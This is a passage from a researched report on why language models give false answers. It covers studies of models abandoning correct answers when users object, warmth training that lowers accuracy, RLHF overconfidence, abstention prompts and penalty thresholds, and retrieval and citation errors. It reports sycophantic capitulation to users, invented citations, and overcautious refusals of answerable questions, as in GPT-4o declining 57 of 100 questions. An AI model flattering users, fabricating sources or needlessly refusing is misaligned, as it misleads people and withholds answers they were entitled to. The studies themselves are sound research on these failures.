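The other behaviour was abandoning a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be measured mostly kept their answers. Every later version changed correct answers more often than its base model did, starting with the fine-tuned versions. Preference training then made this worse in OLMo 2 but better in Tülu 3. If the user named a wrong alternative, models that had gone through fine-tuning or later training switched to it 61–100% of the time, and most did so nearly as often when they had strongly favoured the right answer.

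The base models that Yang and colleagues tested often abandoned correct answers, while those that Yao and colleagues tested mostly did not. This may be because Yang's team used a series of increasingly elaborate rebuttals, ending with citations, while Yao's team objected without giving a reason. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways that researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of the studies they reviewed asked people how they perceived the answers.

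Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. They measure the correct answer's lead over the suggested one in log-probability, and how much a suggestion reduces that lead. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%. The lead is log(60/20), or 1.1, so a suggestion that reduces it by 1.5 changes the answer. If later training changes the probabilities to 95% and 1%, the lead is 4.6 and the same suggestion no longer changes the answer. The later model looks less sycophantic, although the suggestion had the same effect on its odds.

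These results weaken the claim that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy. They do not rule out that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to it in the GPT-4o update, because neither team tested such ratings as a reward. A model can already be sycophantic after fine-tuning and become more so when a developer changes its rewards. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy increased during that stage.

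### Training a model to sound warm

A developer can also make a model less truthful by changing its tone, without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbot answers from 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

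The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap widened to 11 points when the user added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and it also grew when the user expressed sadness. Two models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the errors. The warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

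OpenAI's testers had noticed a change in tone before the April release. Ibrahim and colleagues studied a different kind of training, so their results do not show what caused OpenAI's problem, but they do suggest that a change in tone is a reason to recheck accuracy.

### Confidence before and after RLHF

Preference training can affect a model's confidence as well as its answers. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model but much less so after later training, which included RLHF.

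A possible reason is that pretraining favours accurate probabilities, while maximising a reward favours the best-scoring answer, even when that answer is only somewhat likely to be right. Suppose a base model accurately gives option A a 70% chance of being right and option B 30%, and the reward model scores them 0.7 and 0.3. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of A by about 7.4, which raises its probability to roughly 95%. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model is now overconfident. This can happen even if the raters have no bias towards agreement.

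An experiment with three versions of Mistral 7B fits this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base model with a fine-tuned version and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It reports that the last version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

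GPT-3.5 was badly overconfident on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers to which GPT-3.5 gave an average probability of about 96% were right only 55% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4. Declining to answer whenever the probability was below 90% would therefore still have let through many of GPT-3.5's wrong answers. The comparison does not include a base version of GPT-3.5, so it does not show whether RLHF caused the overconfidence.

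A model's calibration can get worse without the model giving more false answers. On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. Raters can teach a model to reject a well-known myth because many of them know it is false.

### What a user can judge

Ratings work well when users can see the fault. A programmer can tell whether code runs, and anyone can tell when a chatbot has ignored an instruction or refused a harmless request. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings also come from real use, so they can reveal problems that a developer never thought to test for.

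Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are much less informative about facts the user is trying to find out. Suppose 1,000 people ask when the Westerbrook library opened and the model answers 1908. If 50 know better and click thumbs-down, while the other 950 click thumbs-up, the false answer gets 95% positive ratings. An honest "I don't know" would score lower if more than 5% of users marked it down as unhelpful. More ratings would not help, because they would only measure the same preference more precisely.

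The court cases show the same difference. Frederick Riehl had the real complaint, so he could have checked the invented one against it before clicking thumbs-down. Steven Schwartz trusted ChatGPT's invented decisions enough to file them, so he might well have clicked thumbs-up.

Developers can get better information about whether answers are true by asking people to check them against sources before rating them. This costs more than collecting free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it still depends on the sources containing the answer.

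## Asking a model to admit what it does not know

Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases that supported his argument, and it made some up. A more careful user might have told it to say so if it could not provide real ones. This instruction gives the model no new information, so comparing its answers with and without the instruction shows how many false answers it could have withheld.

### Fifty questions and one instruction

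Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Each model received 50 questions to answer from supplied text. The text contained the answer to ten of them. For the other 40, the text was missing, lacked the answer or contained two contradictory sources, so the right response was to decline. Ten of those 40 included a demand for a confident reply. In one run, the system prompt included an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient.

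| Model | Errors without the instruction | Errors with it | Answerable questions wrongly declined with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 10 |

Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that it could decline to answer removed 22 of its 25 errors, so even this model could respond correctly to most of the questions.

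Ten answerable questions are too few to measure needless refusals. A model that wrongly declined 30% of such questions would still decline at most one of the ten about 15% of the time. Hintsanen also wrote the questions for the experiment and tried only one wording of the instruction. Comparing a question with a text in the prompt is also probably easier for a model than judging whether it learned a fact in pretraining.

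A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, with no supporting text. Without the instruction, all three models answered every question. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined all 100, while GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 62. Hintsanen counted every answer as an error, even a correct one, so the test measures whether a model follows the instruction. A chatbot with a perfect score would refuse to correct even a well-known myth.

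### The cost in correct answers

Two larger experiments used only questions that have an answer, so every refusal either avoided an error or lost a correct answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many on obscure subjects, and told models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four answers and then with declining as a fifth option. In the second prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. The table gives results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates for the first two models.

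| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | None | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | Must choose an answer | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| | May decline | 30 | 13 | 57 |

GPT-5 mini lost one correct answer for every two wrong ones it avoided, and Gemini did slightly better. GPT-4o lost more correct answers than wrong ones. Declining the same number of questions at random would have left it with about 28 correct and 16 wrong answers per 100, so its choices were only slightly better than chance. The smaller Llama 3 8B declined nearly every question when Zong and colleagues gave it the "I don't know" instruction.

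GPT-4o's probabilities indicated whether it was right much better than its refusals suggest. When it had to choose an answer, it gave its correct choices a higher probability than its wrong ones about 90% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues also varied an internal confidence signal in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and the share of questions it declined ranged from 7% to 67%. When a prompt allows refusals, a model can therefore draw on an existing signal of uncertainty, but it may do so poorly.

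### The rule that sets a penalty

An instruction to decline "if uncertain" does not specify how uncertain the model should be. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed adding a threshold, t, to test questions: "Answer only if you are > t confident". A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then

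expected score = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, answering has an expected score above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The 2025 paper misprinted this penalty as 2. With that penalty, answering would raise the average score whenever the chance of being right was above two-thirds, so a model with a 70% chance would score higher by answering against the instruction. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives the correct figure of 3.

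The *Nature* paper also describes an equivalent rule, in which a wrong answer earns nothing and declining earns t points. At t = 0.75, a model should again answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. In the Westerbrook example, the most likely year had a probability of 50%, so the model should decline at t = 0.75 and answer 1908 at t = 0.25. That answer would be false, because the rule uses the model's own probabilities without correcting them.

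### Whether models follow the threshold

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose. With a penalty of one point per error, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

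In other tests, models barely responded to penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of up to 100 points. At that penalty, answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 99%. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found similar results in models including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The type of question may explain the difference, since SimpleQA asks for isolated facts while these tests used exam problems. None of the three teams tested this explanation.

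A model can also decline many questions without following the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from four families, varying the wording while keeping the threshold at 0.75.

| Wording | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Standard rule | 20% |
| Rule stated as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
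| Permission to decline, with no threshold | 55% |
| Rule with a request for a short answer | 9% |
| Rule with a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

The last wording seems to make the models very cautious. Yet when Moon used it and raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of questions the models declined fell by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen or stayed the same. Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. Their decisions still barely depended on the threshold. Two larger models, with 14 billion parameters, did respond to the threshold in this simpler task, but hardly used it when deciding whether to answer real questions.

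Asking for a brief answer, as many users do for convenience, cut refusals by more than half. The effect was even larger on a model that Moon had fine-tuned to decline according to a threshold. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 93%. This may be because a short answer leaves less room for a caveat, but the experiment does not show this.

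Kumaran and colleagues also found that a threshold prompt that worked on GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma until they tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most refusals. GPT-4o did not follow the rule closely either. According to Moon, it declined 47% of the questions in that study even at a threshold of 10%. Declining never made sense at that threshold, because each question had four options and a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

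Training a model with Kalai and colleagues' instruction may not be enough to make it follow the instruction. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment that tried this, with a randomly chosen threshold in each example's prompt. The share of questions the model declined still did not depend on the threshold.

Mohamadi and colleagues had more success when they trained a separate model for each penalty. On mathematics problems, raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while refusals rose from almost none to 34%. A single model trained with varying penalties responded only weakly to the penalty in the prompt. It seems easier to train a model to a fixed level of caution than to let users adjust it.

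### Stated confidence and reasoning

A user can ask the model for an answer and the percentage chance that it is right, then decide whether to rely on the answer. According to Wang and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence RLHF-trained models stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. This made the method attractive for chatbots, because RLHF can distort their token probabilities.

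Newer models still report far too much confidence on hard questions. Wang and colleagues measured this on Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 84 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points |
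| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 58 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 74 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 47 points |

The gaps would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Even so, the percentages could improve on the models' own decisions about when to answer. When software withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold, GPT-5 mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. That was still below the zero it would have scored by declining every question.

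Reasoning before answering improved DeepSeek's calibration, but its decisions about when to decline matched its stated confidence less often, 12% of the time compared with 18% without reasoning. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that reasoning models were no better at responding to penalties. However, in OpenAI's 2025 post, Kalai and colleagues reported that GPT-5 made up significantly fewer facts than earlier models, especially when reasoning.

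Zong and colleagues combined several of these techniques in one prompt that asked for a confidence score, offered 0.4 points for declining, set a one-point penalty for errors and added principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Under this scoring, answering is better than declining when the chance of being right is above 70%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave 36 correct and 20 wrong answers, more of both than with the plain "I don't know" instruction. Selecting the same number of answers by highest stated confidence gave 38 correct and 18 wrong. The longer prompt was better on average across the three models tested, but its extra instructions did not help GPT-5 mini choose which questions to answer.

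### Comparing several answers

When a model has no information about a fact, its guesses often vary. DeepSeek, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Manakul and colleagues used this variation in SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that samples several answers to the same prompt and treats a statement as suspect if the other samples do not support it. The method helped separate false sentences from true ones in biographies written by GPT-3.

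For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler version on current models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined otherwise. The prompts for the answers did not mention penalties. The wrong and declined shares below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | One answer: correct / wrong / declined | Two answers compared: correct / wrong / declined |
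|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for each correct one it lost. This is a better ratio than the plain instruction achieved in the earlier experiments, though those used different questions. The method takes three requests to the model instead of one.

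The method fails when a model repeats the same error. With the Westerbrook probabilities of 50% for 1908, 40% for 1912 and 10% for the true year, 1921, two independent answers would agree on 1908 25% of the time, on 1912 16% and on 1921 only 1%. Keeping only the answers that agree would reduce false answers from 90% to 41%, but about 98% of the answers kept would be wrong, and their agreement would make this user more confident in them.

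Hintsanen found a similar weakness in software that compared three answers, checked whether rewording the question changed the reply, and measured how many words the reply shared with the supplied text. The software blocked none of the ten answerable questions. But when two sources contradicted each other, it let GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answer 70% of the time, because they repeatedly drew their answers from the same source. Combining it with the instruction to abstain reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors only from three to two and took about 22 requests per question.

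### Checking a draft

A model can also check its own answer. In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed chain-of-verification, in which the model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers them separately and revises the draft. They reported fewer false statements in lists and longer texts. Answering the questions separately keeps the draft's errors from influencing the check. This matters because, as the snowballing experiment showed, models often recognise their own false claims in a new conversation.

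Moon tested a shorter check on the small open models. In a new chat, each model saw a question and its own earlier answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. Software gave the answer only if the probability of a "correct" verdict was high enough. With unadjusted probabilities and a threshold of 0.75, the check did worse than declining every question. Moon then adjusted the probabilities using questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" wording, they had answered only 7% and got 82% of those right.

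That improvement depended on basing the adjustment on questions similar to those the models would be asked. When Moon based it on a set of trivia questions and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the models again did worse than if they had declined every question. A developer who wants to rely on such a check therefore needs a sample of similar questions with correct answers.

Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is a weaker check, because neither a changed answer nor a repeated one is good evidence of what is true. The question gives the model no new evidence but suggests that its answer was wrong. In the experiments on sycophancy, chat models often abandoned correct answers when a user objected. A model can also stick to a false answer, as ChatGPT did when it assured Schwartz that *Varghese* was real.

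### Facts that no instruction can supply

Another common suggestion is to set the temperature to zero, but this only makes the model repeat its most likely answer, true or false, so comparing samples would no longer reveal uncertainty. Moon ran the main tests at the equivalent of zero temperature, and models told never to decline still answered 39–65% of the questions wrongly.

Telling a model to guess when unsure can sometimes produce a correct answer it would otherwise not give. Kalai and colleagues tested this instruction on GPT-5 mini. On SimpleQA, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but wrong ones rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right, so most of the refusals had been justified.

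A better prompt could at most make the model decline to answer those questions more reliably. To answer them, the model would need the missing information, for example from a document the user pastes in or a search engine retrieves.

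## Giving the model a search engine

A chatbot with web search can look for a page about the Westerbrook library and add the page's text to the prompt before answering. Without search, the model gave the true opening year, 1921, a probability of only 10%. If the prompt contains the words "opened to the public in 1921", the model will very probably write 1921, because copying a year from the prompt is much easier than recalling one it barely learned.

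The model still generates its answer token by token, however, and the search adds several points at which something can go wrong.

### The steps of a search

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong in Westerbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The model or separate software judges whether the question needs a search | It skips the search, so the year is still a guess |
| Write a query | The model turns the question into search terms | It leaves out the county and finds another town called Westerbrook |
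| Rank | The search engine scores pages and returns the best ones | A travel blog that gives 1908 comes above the town archive |
| Select passages | Software extracts parts of the pages and puts them in the prompt | The year appears only in a scanned document that the software can't read |
| Answer | The model writes a reply from the prompt | It mistakes the year building work began for the opening year |
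| Cite | The model or separate software links the claims to pages | It gives the right year but links to a page that does not mention it |

ChatGPT failed at the first step in January 2026, when it denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro without searching.

Many systems rank passages by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to a question and to the passages that answer it. To compare two embeddings, the software multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. If the question's embedding is (0.9, 0.2), a passage with the embedding (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.78 and one with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.27, so the first ranks higher. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

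The score measures whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether it is true. A sentence that dates the library to 1908 scores about as high as one that dates it to 1921. Web search engines also use signals such as how many sites link to a page, but a widely linked page can still be wrong.

### From a Wikipedia index to ChatGPT search

In 2020 Patrick Lewis, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, gave the method its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They connected a language model to 21 million passages from Wikipedia. The system retrieved several passages for each question and combined the answers that the model would give with each one:

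P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) · P(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages. Suppose the system gives the town archive's page on the Westerbrook library a weight of 0.7 and the travel blog 0.3. If the model answers 1921 with a probability of 95% after reading the archive's page and 5% after reading the blog, the total probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. With the weights swapped, it would be 32%. Current chatbots usually put all the passages into one prompt, so the model itself has to weigh conflicting pages.

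Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the documents updates the system's answers without retraining. They listed 82 political offices, such as president of Peru, whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 office holders with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 holders with a 2018 copy. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy was 12% or less.

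In December 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a research system that could search the live web. It was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to use a text-only browser, in which it could send queries to Bing, follow links and save quotations to cite. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost a year later without web search.

Microsoft was first to offer a major chatbot with search, opening its Bing chatbot to a limited group on 7 February 2023. OpenAI added search to ChatGPT in stages.

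| Date | Change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI announces plugins, including an experimental browser for a small group |
| May 2023 | All paying subscribers can try browsing |
| 3 July 2023 | OpenAI switches browsing off because it sometimes reproduced the full text of pages |
| 27 September 2023 | Browsing returns for subscribers |
| 31 October 2024 | ChatGPT search opens to subscribers |
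| 16 December 2024 | Search opens to everyone with an account |
| 5 February 2025 | Search no longer requires an account |

### Conversations that require sources

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how much search helps with difficult questions. They wrote 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. They had another language model play the user and ask two follow-up questions in each conversation, and they prompted the tested models to cite a source for every factual claim.

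To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and took at most five claims from each answer. Software searched the web for each claim's source, opened the full text where it could, including PDF files, and passed the relevant parts to a language model. The model checked whether the cited work existed with the details given and whether it supported the claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as a hallucination.

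One such claim was that OpenAI's SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The tested model cited the right paper, but that paper states that the answers should not change over time. Checking that the paper exists would not have exposed the error.

Programming answers rarely have sources to cite, so the researchers judged each one as a whole. An answer failed if it installed, imported or called something that does not exist.

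| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming, but both increases could be due to chance.

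These rates don't measure how often the models made false statements, because a claim can be true even if the cited work does not support it. A model without search also has to cite from memory, which is hard even when it has learned the fact. The 60% for Claude without search therefore probably overstates how often a user would have been misinformed. It better measures how often someone who followed the citations would have failed to confirm the answer.

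Fan and colleagues also reported separate rates for the two kinds of failure on research questions. With search, Claude's false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The categories overlap because a work that does not exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the false references from the overall rate leaves the claims that cited a real work correctly but went beyond its contents.

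| Model, research questions | Supported | Real source, unsupported claim | False reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 24.7% | 47.2% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, search | 47.4% | 46.2% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 16.0% | 45.4% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 70.4% | 22.6% | 7.0% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's false references. But when the model cited a real work for a claim, the work still didn't support the claim nearly half the time, almost the same share as without search. The invented *Varghese* opinion contained similar errors, misquoting or misusing real cases.

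Part of the reason is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The choice of sources probably also mattered. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited far more encyclopedic sources. A model can do better on this test by citing an encyclopedia it has read than by citing an original study it could not open.

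The judging software also made mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The software agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the judgements about content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgements. Because the software differed from the students on about one content judgement in eight, the large differences in the table are more reliable than the exact rates.

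Models did worse in longer conversations in the fields that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, much as an early false statement led to others in the snowballing experiment.

### Legal research tools

Most of HalluHard's legal questions came from an earlier test of products sold to lawyers. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three research tools that retrieve documents from legal databases. LexisNexis had advertised its tool's linked citations as "100% hallucination-free".

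The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, often because it declined to answer. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%.

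The advertisement could be accurate in a narrow sense, since a link to a real case is not an invented citation. But a lawyer needs the case to support the argument. Westlaw's tool attributed a statement to the federal bankruptcy rules that is not in them. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although in 2022 the Supreme Court had overturned the decision behind it.

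The abortion answer shows why retrieval is difficult in law. An overturned decision can match a question's wording perfectly, and thousands of later documents discuss it. The system needs separate information about which decisions still apply and which courts' decisions bind the court in question.

The researchers tested the tools in 2024, and the companies have changed them since. Lawyers are better off with such a tool than with an ordinary chatbot that can't search, but even the best of the three gave a false or unsupported answer to about one question in six.

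### Short questions and Google's AI Overviews

Search works much better when the question has a short answer that is easy to find. Without search, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA correctly. Fan and colleagues report that it reached 95.1% with search. They note that about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong, which leaves little room for improvement.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, have also done well on this test. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to enter SimpleQA's questions into Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports the results. Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported the correct answers. The middle two rows are calculated from its figures.

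| | October, with Gemini 2 | February, with Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct and fully supported by the links | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Accuracy rose, but the links became less useful. In February, a user who clicked on them could fully confirm an answer only about 40% of the time. This may be because Gemini 3 had learned more of the answers in training and relied less on the pages it found, but Oumi's test cannot show that.

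Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Google's internal tests found Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without Google Search. Kalai and colleagues measured the same rate for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA. Search seems to have removed about two-thirds of the errors, but the comparison is rough because, according to The Decoder, Google's search was probably running a smaller version of Gemini 3.

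Sims also reports an estimate of more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. This is one-tenth of Google's roughly five trillion searches a year, converted to an hourly rate. It assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA, which includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. The true number is probably much lower. Google called Oumi's study flawed for similar reasons and pointed out that SimpleQA contains errors. Oumi also used its own AI model to check the answers, which adds some errors.

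A more recent analysis found better support for the claims in AI Overviews. In November, Petrova (*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, 2026) reported that one claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources. This may conflict less with Oumi's results than it seems, because it counts single claims, while Oumi counted whole answers. If every answer contained seven claims, each with an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, 56% of answers would include at least one unsupported claim. The searches also differed, so the two figures do not show whether Google's summaries improved between February and November.

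Google's FACTS benchmark tests some steps of retrieval separately. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for late-2025 models.

| Model | From memory | With web search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

Each column uses different questions, so the table does not measure how much search improves performance on the same task. Claude's low score from memory is probably due partly to caution, since it declined a third of the questions in Kalai and colleagues' test and declined questions earn no credit in this score. The last column is the most informative about retrieval because the model already had the right document and did not have to decide whether to search, write a query or rank pages. Even so, at least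 about three in ten answers fell short.

### Questions about the news

Questions about news are a harder test of retrieval, because the model wasn't trained on recent events and has to rely on what it finds. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

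The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%, and an answer could have both kinds of problem. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death and the election of Leo XIV, an error that search should prevent.

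Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of poor sourcing. The models were broadly comparable, so the difference suggests that the quality of answers depends heavily on how a company connects its model to search and displays the sources.

The broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies use their journalism, and "significant problem" covers more than false statements. The 20% figure is therefore a better guide to how often users received seriously inaccurate news. That is still more than twice the 9% that Oumi found on SimpleQA, where the answers are short and have been online for years.

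### Invented, misread and false sources

Errors in answers with citations have three different causes, and a reader needs a different check for each.

| Error | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A chatbot cites a news article at an address that does not exist | Open the link |
| Misread source | Google found the page listing Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, then denied any record of his induction | Read the page |
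| False source | A chatbot accurately repeats a fake medical paper | Compare the page with independent sources |

A search engine does not guarantee that a chatbot's links are real. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) tested eight AI search tools by giving each one excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for the headline, publisher, date and address. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results, but the tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the requests. Of the 200 addresses that Grok 3 gave, 154 led to error pages. A chatbot can generate an address token by token, just as ChatGPT generated case citations, unless the software restricts it to pages it has retrieved.

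A model can misread even a simple page. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google's AI Overview found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. In another case, it drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave conflicting information, and dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986.

More careful reading cannot solve the problem of false sources. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by the blue light of screens. In 2024 she posted two fake papers about it online. The papers contained obvious jokes and a statement that they were made up, but several chatbots later described the disease to users as real.

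HalluHard's judging method would have passed such an answer, because the cited paper exists and supports the claim. Tests like this measure whether an answer matches its source, so they miss errors in the source.

The fake papers could have reached the chatbots through a search or through training data. False information spreads much faster through search, because a false page can affect results as soon as the search engine indexes it, but can affect a model's training only when the developer next collects data. Sims describes a BBC journalist who published a blog post that falsely ranked its author first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and found Google repeating it the next day.

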